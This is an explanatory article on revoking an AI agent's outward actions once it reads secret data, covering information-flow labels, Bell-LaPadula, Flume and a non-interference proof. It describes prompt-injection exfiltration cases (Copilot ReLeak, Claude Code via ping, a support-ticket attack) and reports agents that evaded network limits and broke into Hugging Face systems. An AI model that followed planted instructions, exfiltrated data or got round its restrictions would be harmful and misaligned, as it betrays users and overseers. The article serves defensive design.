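# Revoking an AI agent's right to act once it has read secret data

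## AI agents, secrets and the ways data gets out

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. Companies give agents access to mailboxes, source code, customer records and passwords because much useful work needs them, and the same agents can usually send messages or fetch web pages. An agent with both kinds of access can pass secret data to someone who has no right to it. One proposed safeguard is a revocation rule. Once secret data has entered the text the agent works from, the rule bars the agent for the rest of the session from any action that an outsider could observe. The rule belongs to information-flow control, a family of methods that computer scientists began developing for ordinary software in the 1970s and have recently adapted to agents.

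### The agent loop

The language model inside an agent only produces text. To use a tool, such as a function that searches a mailbox or runs a command on a computer, it writes a request in a fixed format that names the tool and gives its arguments. A separate program carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again, repeating this cycle until the model writes a final answer. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) calls this program the interpreter and describes it as regular, deterministic software.

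*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's conversation as a list of messages: the developer's standing instructions, the user's task, the model's tool requests and the tools' results. At every turn, the loop joins the whole list so far into a single string, called the agent's context, and feeds it to the model. The context window is the maximum length of text the model can take in at once. Because the context includes earlier tool results, a spreadsheet that the agent opened in its second step is normally still part of the input at its ninth.

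Because the model's tool calls pass through the interpreter, a few lines of conventional code can refuse a call whatever the model has written. Without that, no rule about an agent's actions would be enforceable. It is harder to tell which data in the shared context influenced an action. Suppose an agent reads a salary spreadsheet and later drafts an invitation to a team lunch. The invitation is probably innocent, but the model computed every word of it from an input that included the salaries. It could have copied a figure, paraphrased one, or picked a restaurant to suit the incomes in the table. In a conventional program, an engineer can often trace which variables feed an output, but doing the same for a language model is an open problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, among others, concludes that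 for now one can only assume that the output depends on every source in the input. Costa and colleagues make the same assumption, which never misses a real dependence but records many that do not exist, and they grant that it may be too cautious.

### How secret data leaves

Exfiltration is the movement of secret data to someone not entitled to read it. Even tools that aren't designed to send data can cause it. In the threat model of Costa and colleagues, outsiders can see the effects of some tool calls, but not what passes between the agent and its model. For example, a request for a web page shows the server's owner the full address, including any password in it. Loading an image can leak data in the same way, because the image also has an address.

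*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that needed only `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer responds. The product asked a human to approve many commands that could send data to unknown places but let `ping` run freely. Before `ping` can reach a named machine, however, it has to look the name up in the internet's directory system, and the attacker's instructions made the agent put the stolen data into the name. Hence the broad category that a revocation rule needs, the outward action: any action whose effect someone outside the set of permitted readers can observe. (Covert channels, such as the timing of an agent's actions, stretch it further still.)

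Agents leak data for different reasons. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), which describes a command shell the team built for agents, names prompt injection, model mistakes and "goal pressure" as separate causes of unsafe behaviour. The position paper makes nearly the same distinction between external manipulation, model errors and misaligned objectives.

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. Models follow instructions anywhere in their input, and cannot reliably tell the user's from a stranger's once everything has been "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

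*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published in December 2026, describes three attacks of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails, chats and files. The attacker sends the victim an email containing hidden instructions, and the attack works even if the victim never opens it. When the victim later asks Copilot for something ordinary, Copilot retrieves the email, and the instructions make it send private data to the attacker's server through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Microsoft had closed all three routes by mid-November and that the researchers know of no real attacks that used them.

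An agent can do the same damage by mistake, with no attacker present. Adam and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to start a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and then to publish the whole project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The file contains a private API key, in effect a password for an online service. The agent copies the file with one tool and publishes the project, including the key, with another, the version-control program Git. The Brown researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, but give no rate. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file read the computer's stored variables instead and leaked live passwords.

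The remaining cause is a model that leaks data in pursuit of a goal its user did not set. Clear examples are harder to find. The closest in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is an incident at OpenAI involving agents under internal evaluation with some safeguards switched off. The agents got around their network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker directed them, but they were still working on the evaluation tasks, so the incident is better evidence of agents using unauthorised means than of agents pursuing their own goals.

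A filter for planted instructions would not have kept the user's API key from ending up on GitHub. Restricting where secret data may go is appealing largely because the restriction applies whatever the cause of the leak.

### Willison's three conditions

Theft by prompt injection, on Willison's account, needs an agent that combines three things, which he calls the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data
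- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally

Removing any one of the three stops the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to get the data out. One of his examples is a GitHub tool server that supplied all three by itself. It could read private code, read public issues, which anyone can file, and create pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that could carry the private code out.

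Willison observes that vendors have usually responded by blocking the specific route that an attack used. Copilot's record suggests that this leaves other routes open. In 2025, Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot that hid data in the address of a link, and Willison (2025) noted that June that a fix had been released. The next year, the three ReLeak routes turned up in Copilot, which still combined private data with email from strangers.

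The trifecta describes theft by an outsider, so it does not cover every leak. The API key leaked without any untrusted content, because access to a secret and a way to send data out were enough. A strict revocation rule, triggered by reading secret data alone, would therefore cover cases missed by looser rules that also require untrusted content, or by Meta's Rule of Two, a guideline built on much the same three conditions.

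Checking each of the agent's actions separately would not help either. Copying a file between folders on the user's own machine is harmless, and publishing the project is exactly what the user asked for, so a checker that sees one call at a time has no reason to block either one. Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission at one boundary does not imply permission at the next, so an agent allowed to read a document is not necessarily allowed to transmit it. Kim and colleagues find the same problem with fixed lists of approved websites. Fetching a page from a public site is normally fine, but not when the address contains confidential data, so always permitting the site is insecure and always blocking it is too restrictive. Cutting the agent off from the network entirely would have protected the API key, but Adam and colleagues expect users to quickly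 disable such a restriction to get their work done.

When the agent asks to publish material, the checker needs a history of what has gone into it, but has none. Some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey look for forbidden patterns in a record of earlier calls. Information-flow control carries a summary of the history along with the data.

### Labels and the join

The summary is a label, a tag on data that records who may read it (confidentiality) or how far its source is trusted (integrity). *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) phrases these as two questions, "who may observe this data?" and "what sources influenced this data?" *SPA* (2026) traces confidentiality back to the Bell–LaPadula model, which forbids sensitive data from flowing to unauthorised destinations, and integrity to the Biba model, which forbids untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require trustworthy input.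 The Copilot attacks violate both, while publishing the API key violates only confidentiality.

Labels are ordered by a relation written ⊑, which *ACE* (2025) reads as "may flow into". The simplest confidentiality scheme has two labels, with public ⊑ secret, so public text may go into a secret document but secret text may not go into a public one. The simplest integrity scheme has trusted ⊑ untrusted, so trusted text may go into an untrusted document, but the mixture counts as untrusted.

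When an agent combines sources, the result needs a label of its own. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both. If z derives from x and y, then z carries the label ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), a rule that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) sets out in a framework it credits to Denning's work of 1976. Researchers call an ordered set of labels of this kind a lattice. (Strictly, a lattice also has a greatest lower bound for every pair of labels, which Costa and colleagues point out that agents do not need.)

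Two levels are too coarse for an office, where different people may read different documents, so a confidentiality label can instead list the permitted readers. Costa and colleagues give an example. Persons A, B and C may read document x, and persons B, C and D may read document y. An agent reads both and writes a summary. The summary might contain something from y, which A may not see, or something from x, which D may not see. That leaves B and C:

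{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The join is an intersection because a shorter list of readers is a stricter label. The agent may now send its summary to B or C, but not to A, even though A could have opened x directly. If the agent then reads a public web page, the list stays at {B, C}. If it reads a file that only D may see, the list becomes {B, C} ∩ {D}, which is empty, and the agent can't send its output to anyone. Further reading never adds a name back to the list. Integrity labels can list possible writers in the same way, but their join is a union, because anyone who could have written to either source could have shaped the result.

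The agent's context also has a label, called its taint. In the basic design of Costa and colleagues, the context normally starts out trusted and public, and with each new message the software replaces its label with the join of the old label and the message's own. Whatever the model writes next inherits that label. Before a tool call that sends data out, the software checks the label against the recipients and allows the call only if the label allows every recipient to read the data. In the Brown example, only the owner may read the API key, but anyone can read a public GitHub project, so the software refuses to publish.

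It refuses only if the key has entered the context. A copying tool can duplicate a file without showing its contents to the model, so the context label stays public while the secret moves. Kim and colleagues identify this gap for shell commands in general. Their system closes it by keeping a separate label for the shell and storing labels with files, so that a copy stays as restricted as its original. A rule that checks only for exposure, the moment secret data enters the agent's context, would catch the Brown leak only if the agent had opened the configuration file, not if it had just copied it.

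Even when an agent has clearly been exposed to secret data, designers disagree about how tightly to restrict it. The strictest standard, non-interference, requires that secret data have no effect on what outsiders can observe. Costa and colleagues write that enforcing it for agents would essentially mean forbidding publicly visible tool calls after any call that may have read a secret. They judged that too restrictive and chose a weaker guarantee, which blocks direct flows of secret data but lets an observer learn a limited amount from the agent's choice of actions. The revocation rule takes the stricter approach they rejected. What does an agent's owner gain by removing its right to act at the moment of exposure, and how much useful work does the owner give up?

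## What the revocation rule says and how it differs from similar rules

Both answers depend on details that a one-sentence description of the rule leaves out, and products built on the same idea settle those details differently. A revocation rule has four parts. The first is the trigger, and in the strict version exposure to secret data is enough to set it off. The second is the stored state, a record of what the agent has read, which the software around the model keeps out of the model's reach. The third is the set of rights that the agent loses. The fourth is that nothing restores those rights until the session ends, however good the reason.

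### The rule as a state machine

A state machine remembers a value, changes it in a fixed way when something happens, and lets the value determine what may happen next. For the revocation rule the value is a label, s. Let ℓ(m) be the label of a new input m, and let c(a) be the ceiling of an action a, meaning the most restrictive label the agent may carry and still take that action. The whole rule is then:

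- at the start of the session, s ← public
- after each input m, s ← s ⊔ ℓ(m)
- before each action a, allow a only if s ⊑ c(a)

Sending an email has the ceiling public, while a calculation whose result goes back only to the agent has the ceiling secret. Suppose an agent reads a public web page, then the salary spreadsheet from the earlier example, and then tries to email the lunch invitation. After the web page, s = public ⊔ public = public. After the spreadsheet, s = public ⊔ secret = secret. The email requires s ⊑ public, which is now false, so the software refuses to send it, whatever it contains. The agent can still do the calculation. Inputs include the user's messages, so a user who pastes a password into the request triggers the rule before the agent calls any tool.

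The rule needs no further clause to make the loss permanent. A join never lowers a label, so if s is the state at one moment and s′ is the state at any later moment, then s ⊑ s′. If the software could allow action a at the later moment, then s ⊑ s′ ⊑ c(a), so it would have allowed a at the earlier moment too. Therefore, once the software refuses an action, it keeps refusing it. This argument assumes that the ceilings stay fixed and that only the update line writes to s. An administrator who edits a ceiling breaks the first assumption, and a new session, which resets s to public, breaks the second.

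The update also has to finish before the next check. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, a defence that runs in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Argus finishes each update before the program it applies to can make its next request to the system. An agent loop can do the same by updating s when a tool's result arrives, before running the model again. If the model asks to read a document and send an email in the same turn, it wrote the email before it saw the document, so the software can send the email first without breaking the rule.

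### Secret data alone, or secret data and untrusted content

The rule described so far uses the secret-only trigger. The combined trigger also needs an integrity label, so the state becomes a pair of labels, each with its own join. The first label can rise from public to secret, and the second from trusted to untrusted. The software refuses outward actions only when the state is both secret and untrusted.

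| What the agent has read | Secret-only trigger | Combined trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Neither secret data nor untrusted content | May act outward | May act outward |
| Untrusted content only | May act outward | May act outward |
| Secret data only | May not | May act outward |
| Both | May not | May not |

The triggers give different results only for an agent that has read secret data and nothing from a stranger, such as a payroll agent that works entirely from the company's own records. After reading the salaries, it can still email the payslips under the combined trigger, but the secret-only trigger stops it from emailing anyone, which defeats its purpose. However, the combined trigger would also have let the API key go to GitHub. The choice depends on whether the owner fears only outsiders who plant instructions, or also the agent's own mistakes.

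An agent that reads both a secret and untrusted content ends up in the same combined state whichever it reads first, but the order affects what it can send before then. If it reads a secret, sends an email, and then opens a message from a stranger, the software allows that email, because no planted instruction could have shaped it, but refuses the next one. For many agents, the combined trigger hardly differs from the secret-only one. An assistant that starts every session by reading new mail has usually read untrusted content at the first step, and from then on the two triggers work exactly alike.

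### Removing every action or only outward ones

The bluntest version of the rule removes every tool once the agent has read secret data. The agent can then only write its final answer, so it cannot open a second document to check the first. Even that answer may leak the data. A company's support agent, for example, often replies to customers who have no right to see internal records, so its reply is an outward action.

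Removing only outward actions lets the agent go on reading, calculating and saving private notes. But someone has to sort the tools, and the attack on Claude Code through `ping` shows how a harmless-looking command can end up in the wrong group. Sorting by name isn't enough, because writing a file can keep it private or publish it, depending on the folder. A cautious designer would give every tool a ceiling of "public" until someone has shown that only permitted readers can see its effects.

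*SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for the software that surrounds an agent, instead sorts tools into five tiers of rising risk: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. When the system detects an attack, it lowers the highest tier that the agent may use. Unlike the revocation rule, this reduction depends on detecting an attack, so an agent that leaks a password by mistake may never trigger it. The first reduction disables destructive tools, and only the second disables network tools as well. That order is reasonable for limiting damage but the wrong way round for secrecy, because after the first reduction the agent can still send out whatever it has read.

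### Microsoft's ratchet

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, software for attaching policies to agents, includes a tutorial called *DLP with Attribute Ratchets* that builds a working revocation rule (DLP stands for data loss prevention). The tutorial gives each session an attribute called `data_sensitivity` with four ordered values: public, internal, confidential and restricted. The developer declares the attribute monotonic, so code can raise it but never lower it. Because these labels form a single line, the join of two labels is the higher one, and the update becomes s ← max(s, ℓ(m)).

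The sample session runs as follows:

1. The agent reads a public document, and the value stays at public.
2. It reads a confidential report. The policy allows this, and the value rises to confidential.
3. It tries to send an email. The policy denies the `send_email` action whenever the value is confidential or restricted, so the software refuses.
4. An attempt to set the value back to public returns `False` and changes nothing.
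5. A further call raises the value to restricted, because the way up is always open.

In step 2, the sample script raises the value by hand, standing in for a tool that reports the document's classification. In real use, if a tool returned a confidential document without its classification, the session would stay at public and the agent could still send email.

The policy built around the ratchet is looser than a strict revocation rule. By default it allows any action that no rule mentions, so an agent that can no longer send email may still be able to put the report's contents in a web address and fetch it. It forbids file exports only at the restricted level, so an agent holding a confidential report could export it. It also allows cross-border transfers if a data protection officer approves them. The email rule, however, is stricter than it needs to be. It checks the type of action but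 not the recipient, so it also blocks a message to a colleague who is allowed to read the report. The policy is an example from a fifteen-minute tutorial, and a developer could presumably write one that denies by default. But a developer who copied the example unchanged would get a block on email, which is much less than the removal of all outward actions.

A value that can only rise doesn't revoke rights by itself, because the checks determine whether a rise removes rights or adds them. Microsoft also suggests using such a value to record how thoroughly a user has proved their identity, and a policy would normally grant more rights as that value rises.

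### Omnigent and the support ticket

Databricks, a data and AI company, has published a policy for Omnigent, its open-source agent software, that uses the combined trigger. The policy records whether a session has touched private data and whether it has touched untrusted content, and it keeps each record until the session ends. Once a session has touched both, the software refuses any call that could send data out. In *Innocent until combined*, Sinha, Pamulapati and Khawaja call Willison's three conditions "legs".

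Their example is a customer support agent with three tools: one reads internal documents, one reads support tickets and one sends email. An employee asks it to handle ticket 4417, carry out the request in it and email the customer a status update. The attacker wrote the ticket and included a note disguised as routine renewal procedure, with instructions to fetch the latest figures from an internal document on third-quarter revenue, send the customer the update, and copy the figures to an outside "records" mailbox. Without the policy, the agent did all of it.

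With the policy in place, the agent again read the ticket, which changed the state from (public, trusted) to (public, untrusted). It then read the revenue document, which changed the state to (secret, untrusted). When it called the email tool, the software blocked the call, and the agent reported that this had stopped a likely theft. A second ticket came from a customer who wanted a new password-reset link. The agent needed no internal document for this one and replied by email as usual.

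Sinha and colleagues present the second ticket under the heading "No false positives", but the first ticket arguably contains one. Once both records are set, the software refuses every email in that session, including the customer's legitimate status update. Neither run shows what the combined trigger adds, because a secret-only rule would also have refused the first email and allowed the second. The two rules would differ if a manager asked the agent to email the revenue figures to the company's auditors, with no ticket involved, because Omnigent's policy would allow that email and a secret-only rule would refuse it.

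A person decides in advance which tools belong to which leg, and the agent can't change the assignment while it runs, because a planted instruction might otherwise get it to reclassify the revenue document as public. The policy can also depend on a call's arguments, for instance by treating fetches from external addresses as untrusted and fetches from internal ones as safe. A search of internal documents that finds nothing does not count as touching private data, although learning that no such document exists can itself be informative.

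In Omnigent, the combined trigger works like the strict one for sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts and instructs. Sinha and colleagues advise classifying a sub-agent's instructions as untrusted because they come from another agent rather than a trusted person. Every sub-agent therefore starts with one of the two conditions met, and can no longer take outward actions once it reads a private document.

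### Limits that do not depend on what the agent reads

Several common safeguards restrict an agent just as firmly, regardless of its history. The simplest is a sandbox, an isolated environment that fixes in advance what a program inside it can reach. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of a research assistant whose browser runs in a sandbox that holds none of the user's saved logins. The assistant can contact any site at any time, because there is little in the sandbox to steal. Its limits stay the same throughout the task. Under a revocation rule, two agents with identical tools and tasks can end up with different rights because one of them opened a spreadsheet containing secret data.

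A session scope is a more flexible kind of advance limit. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* describes one for the company's cloud databases. An agent working for a user normally inherits everything the user's roles permit, which can include changing live business data. The scope limits the agent to rights that appear both in the user's roles and in the scope. Nothing done inside the session can loosen this limit. A user who has restricted a chat can switch to another scope but cannot remove or relax the restriction without starting a new chat. An administrator outside the session can still edit a named scope, and the change takes effect at the next request, even in sessions already open.

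Like revocation, the scope has no way back, but unlike revocation, it has no trigger. In one of Snowflake's sample scopes, an agent can read any database its user can read, and can write to the user's personal database and to a shared sandbox database. The agent could read a salary table and copy it into the shared database, where anyone with access could see it, because reading the salaries doesn't change where the agent may write. In return, the scope guarantees two things that a revocation rule can't. The owner knows from the start what the agent will be able to do, and the agent never loses a right halfway through a task.

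Scopes can also fail, as any list of removed rights can, when an agent starts a program that has rights the agent lacks. One of Snowflake's ready-made scopes lets an agent read data and run stored programs. Some of those programs run with their owner's rights, so they can change tables even though the agent may only read them. Similarly, if a revocation rule forbids an exposed agent to send email but lets it start a program that does, the agent can still send email through that program.

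### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta names three properties that an agent may have: the ability to process untrustworthy inputs [A], access to sensitive systems or private data [B], and the ability to change state or communicate externally [C]. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two. If a task needs all three, a human must supervise the agent, or the developer must find some other reliable check.

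The Rule of Two is mainly a guide for designing agents. It counts what an agent is able to do, whereas a revocation rule depends on what the agent has done. For example, an assistant with access to a mailbox has property [B] even in a session where it never opens the mailbox. Under a revocation rule, the assistant would keep its right to send until it opened the mailbox.

The two rules also differ on agents that read secrets but no untrusted data. Meta's example is an internal coding agent that can access and change live company systems. The developers filter out data from untrusted authors, and the agent may then read and act freely. A secret-only rule would block the agent's outward actions once it read a secret. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not protect against agent mistakes, which is the risk that remains for the coding agent.

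Meta describes one case that amounts to revocation, though it doesn't use that name. An agent may begin a session with access to the internet and no private data, and later make "a one-way switch" by giving up communication when it opens internal systems. By then it has usually read web pages, so it would meet the combined trigger as well as the strict one. Meta doesn't explain how to build the switch. If the agent gave up all of property [C], it would lose both its outward actions and its ability to make system changes that no outsider can see, because [C] covers both.

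### Checking each recipient

The fuller form of information-flow control uses the same trigger and stored state, but its check depends on who would receive the data. In the example from Costa and colleagues, only B and C may read an agent's summary, so the agent may email B but not A. In the notation above, an email to B has a different ceiling from an email to A. The revocation rule is the special case in which every outward action has the same ceiling, public. Under recipient checks, the agent still loses rights permanently, but it loses them for one recipient at a time.

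Checking each recipient against a list of permitted readers requires more information than a revocation rule does. Someone has to maintain the lists, and the software has to work out who can read what is sent to a mailing list, shared folder or web address. If it gets the recipients wrong, the secret can leak. Under a revocation rule, the software only has to detect whether an action reaches anyone outside.

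Argus, the kernel defence in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, falls between the two. It marks a running program as tainted when the program opens a sensitive file, then marks every file that a tainted program opens for writing and every program that it starts. It therefore tracks a copied secret even if the model never sees the contents. The taint lasts for the session, as in a revocation rule, but a tainted program may still send data to destinations derived from the user's intent. For example, an agent asked to send a report to an accountant can read the report and send it.

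That exception depends on the user having thought about the data as well as the destination. In the Brown University example, GitHub was an intended destination, so under Argus's rule the project could go there with the API key inside it. Either a reader list or a revocation rule that tracked copied files would stop the key.

### The high-water mark

The update line of the revocation rule is more than half a century old. In 1969 Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, described a system that let several people use one IBM computer at once, with files of different military classifications on it. ADEPT-50 gave each file an authority (unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret) and a set of compartments, which restrict a file to people cleared for a particular subject. For each job, meaning one user's session of work, it kept a running history of the files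 that the job had opened. After the e-th file, f, the history was:

A(e) = max(A(e−1), A(f))

C(e) = C(e−1) ∪ C(f)

A is the authority and C is the set of compartments. A job that opens a secret file in the compartment CRYPTO and then a confidential file in the compartment SENSITIVE has the history (secret, {CRYPTO, SENSITIVE}). This history is again a join, here of labels with two components. Weissman called it the high-water mark, after the ring left in a bathtub at the water's highest level.

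ADEPT-50 used the mark to classify new files. At the time, people disagreed about how a computer should classify a file made from other files. Operations staff feared that too many files would be overclassified, while security officers worried about underclassification. Weissman chose to give each new file the combined classification of everything the job had opened. He wrote that this method "rarely underclassifies" but tends to overclassify files that a job creates late.

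A made-up case shows how labels drift upward, which is now called label creep. A user creates a new dictionary of ordinary English words for a spelling program, opens a top-secret report in the same job, and then closes the dictionary. ADEPT-50 recomputed a new file's classification when the job closed it, so the dictionary became top secret even though nothing in it came from the report. Any later job that opened the dictionary also became top secret, as did any new files that job created. Users without that clearance could no longer check spelling with the dictionary. An existing dictionary would have kept its label, because ADEPT-50 didn't change the labels of existing files. In a system that raised those labels too, one classified job could lock most users out of a shared dictionary by adding a word to it.

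The owner of a file could change its classification afterwards, but Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, warned that routine overclassification is likely to lead to routine downgrading. When people lower labels routinely, it is harder to notice when someone lowers one improperly, whether by mistake or on purpose.

ADEPT-50 stored the state that a revocation rule needs but removed no rights. Landwehr points out that a Trojan horse, a program that secretly leaks data while appearing to do something useful, could copy classified material into an existing unclassified file. The system would label every new file top secret but would not prevent this copying. Otherwise it relied on users to be vigilant, printing the current mark on their terminals about every hundred lines as a reminder.

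### The ban on writing down

The missing check came in the 1970s with the Bell–LaPadula model. Its best-known rule, the star-property, forbids a program from writing to anything classified below the level at which the program is working. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restates it formally. If an untrusted subject u (a user, or a program acting for one) has the right to alter an object n, then

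classification(n) ≥ current-level(u)

A public web server has the lowest classification, so an agent working at the secret level has no right to alter it, which for an agent means no right to send it anything. Subjects that the system's owners trust are exempt, because some program must be able to release information deliberately.

According to Rushby, an earlier version of the property did not use the current level. It required anything a subject could alter to be classified at least as high as anything it could read at the same time. Bell and LaPadula added the current level later and reported that it made the tests simpler. The current level matters for agents because a program could satisfy the earlier version by closing the secret file before opening the public one, and still write out what it remembered. An agent's context likewise retains what it has read, so the rule has to depend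 on what the agent has read and not just on what it has open.

The secret-only revocation rule uses the high-water mark in place of the current level. Each reading raises the agent's level, and the agent then loses the right to write to anything below it.

*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) applies the same idea to integrity in an add-on for the Linux operating system. The add-on, also called LOMAC, gives each file and running program a high or low integrity level. System programs and configuration files are high, while users' files, downloads and programs that read from the network are low. When a high-level program reads a low-level file, LOMAC demotes the program to low and never raises it again. A low-level program cannot change high-level files or send control signals to high-level programs, so a virus that arrives in a download can't spread into the system itself.

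LOMAC demotes every program that reads a download, because it cannot tell which ones the download has taken over. A revocation rule restricts every agent that meets its condition for the same reason. But the rule protects secrecy, while LOMAC protects only integrity, so a program that LOMAC has demoted can still send data over the network. The combined trigger keeps a high-water mark for secrecy and a LOMAC-style record of untrusted reading, and acts only when both have changed.

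Fraser made compromises in LOMAC so that ordinary users would accept it. Its division of files roughly follows the one Linux users already knew, between the administrator's files and everyone else's, so Linux would have refused most of the same actions anyway. LOMAC also lets low-level programs write to terminals and serial lines, although the files that represent those devices are high-level. An owner who applies a revocation rule to agents must similarly judge which exceptions people will insist on, and every exception for an outward action could let secret data out.

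### Refusing the read instead

Under the star-property, a subject must not keep the right to write to an object once the subject's level has risen above the object's. A system can comply by withdrawing the right when the level rises, as revocation does, or by refusing to let the level rise while the subject still holds the right.

Flume, a security system for the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD, takes the second course. *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) describes how Flume labels each program with tags for the kinds of secret it may have seen. Suppose that Bob's private files carry the tag b, and that Bob has downloaded a text editor he doesn't trust. Before the editor can read one of his files, it must request that Flume add b to its label. If the editor has an open network connection, Flume refuses the request, and the editor cannot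 read the file. This is because Flume treats the network as a destination whose label is always empty, and a program may not hold such a connection together with a secret that it has no authority to release.

If the editor first closes the connection, Flume grants the request. The editor can then read Bob's file but can no longer open a connection to the outside. So Flume also removes the right to send, but only after the program has given up its existing connections. A program under Flume has to choose between the secret and the network before it learns the secret, whereas an agent under a revocation rule learns the secret first and finds out afterwards what it can no longer do, perhaps halfway through a task that it can't finish.

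Flume makes programs ask for a new label because automatic changes can themselves leak data. Krohn and Tromer, in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, demonstrate the problem on systems with floating labels, which rise by themselves whenever a program receives secret data. (DIFC is decentralised information-flow control, in which ordinary programs as well as a central administrator can create labels.) In their example, a program that knows the secret bits 01 wants to pass them to an accomplice whose label must stay empty:

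1. The accomplice starts two helper programs with empty labels and assumes for the moment that both bits are 0.
2. The program with the secret sends a message to the first helper, because the first bit is 0. It sends nothing to the second helper, because the second bit is 1.
3. The system raises the first helper's label automatically, and that helper can no longer write to the accomplice.
4. After an agreed wait, the second helper, which has heard nothing, tells the accomplice to change the second bit to 1.

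The accomplice now has 01, and its label is still empty. With more helpers the method carries more bits, and Krohn and Tromer estimate that it could leak kilobits per second on Asbestos, an operating system with floating labels. The method fails under Flume, where each helper has to choose its label before any message arrives. A helper can receive the secret only if it adds the tag, and adding the tag stops it from reporting to the accomplice.

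The update line s ← s ⊔ ℓ(m) is a floating label. A single agent has no helpers to exploit it with, but an agent that can start sub-agents might be able to exploit it if the software keeps a separate state for each of them. Flume's approach would prevent this by making an agent declare, before each sensitive read, that it is ready to give up its outward actions. But an agent often can't judge whether a document is worth losing those actions until it has read it, and a user who asks it to "look through the contract folder and tell the supplier what we need" may not know either.

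## The argument that revocation prevents leaks, premise by premise

An agent may give up its outward actions before a sensitive read, as under Flume, or lose them just after it, as under a revocation rule. In both cases, the owner accepts the restriction so that outsiders learn nothing about the secret. A short proof shows that the secret-only trigger achieves this, but it depends on four assumptions about the surrounding software, and agent developers can easily violate any of them.

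### What non-interference requires

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined the promise precisely and called it non-interference. They treat a system as a machine that several users operate by issuing commands. A command can change the machine's state, and each user sees an output that depends on that state. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

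To test this, take any sequence of commands, w, and strike out every command that came from the first group, G. Call what remains purge(w), and write out(w, u) for what user u sees after the machine has carried out w. Then G does not interfere with a second group, G′, if for every w and every u in G′:

out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u)

For example, let G be a company's payroll clerks and G′ the visitors to its website. The clerks may change salaries, but the website must look the same to every visitor as it would if the clerks had never logged in.

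The revocation rule fails the test if an agent's reads of secret data are struck out in the same way. Suppose an agent reads the salary spreadsheet and then tries to email a supplier. The software blocks the email, which would have gone through without the read. A supplier who was expecting it might guess that the agent had read something secret, though not what. The rule can only satisfy a version of the test that keeps the read and varies the data. In that version, the agent opens the same spreadsheet in two sessions, with different salaries in it each time, and outsiders must see the same thing in both.

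Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues analysed the non-interference specifications of a range of formally verified systems and found that they differ, often in small ways that make it harder to tell what they mean for security. A vendor that claims non-interference for an agent therefore needs to say which sessions it is comparing.

### The proof for the secret-only trigger

We can compare two sessions that have the same user request, the same public data and the same random numbers used to choose the model's words. They differ only in the secret, which is x in one session and x′ in the other.

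Before exposure, the two sessions run identically. They start with the same context. Whenever their contexts match, the model writes the same request, the software makes the same decision and the tool returns the same result, so the contexts still match at the next step. Outsiders who reply to the agent have received the same messages in both sessions. The agent also reads the secret at the same step in both, because it decided to do so based on the same context.

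After exposure, the two sessions' contexts differ, and the model may write anything. But the state s equals secret in both sessions, every outward action has a ceiling of public, and a join never lowers s. The software therefore refuses every outward action from then on. Outsiders see the same actions up to the moment of exposure and none afterwards, whatever the secret's value.

This holds for every choice of random numbers, so the chance that outsiders observe a particular series of actions, o, does not depend on the secret:

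P(o | x) = P(o | x′)

By Bayes' rule, P(x | o) = P(x). Someone who thought a particular four-digit PIN had a one in ten thousand chance of being correct before the session should give it the same chance after watching everything the agent did.

Goguen and Meseguer also cover rights that change while a system runs. In their conditional form of noninterference, a group using certain commands does not interfere with another group if some condition on the history holds. For a revocation rule, the group is the agent, the commands are its outward actions, and the condition is that the history contains an exposure. One of their examples is a command that permanently moves a user to the lowest security level, whereas a revocation rule permanently moves the agent to a higher one.

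### Why the model's honesty does not matter

The proof assumes only one thing about the model, that the same input and the same random numbers produce the same output. It therefore holds whether the model is careless, has been taken over by a planted instruction, or is trying to leak the secret for its own purposes. Goguen and Meseguer's definition is just as strong, because "every w" includes the commands a saboteur would choose.

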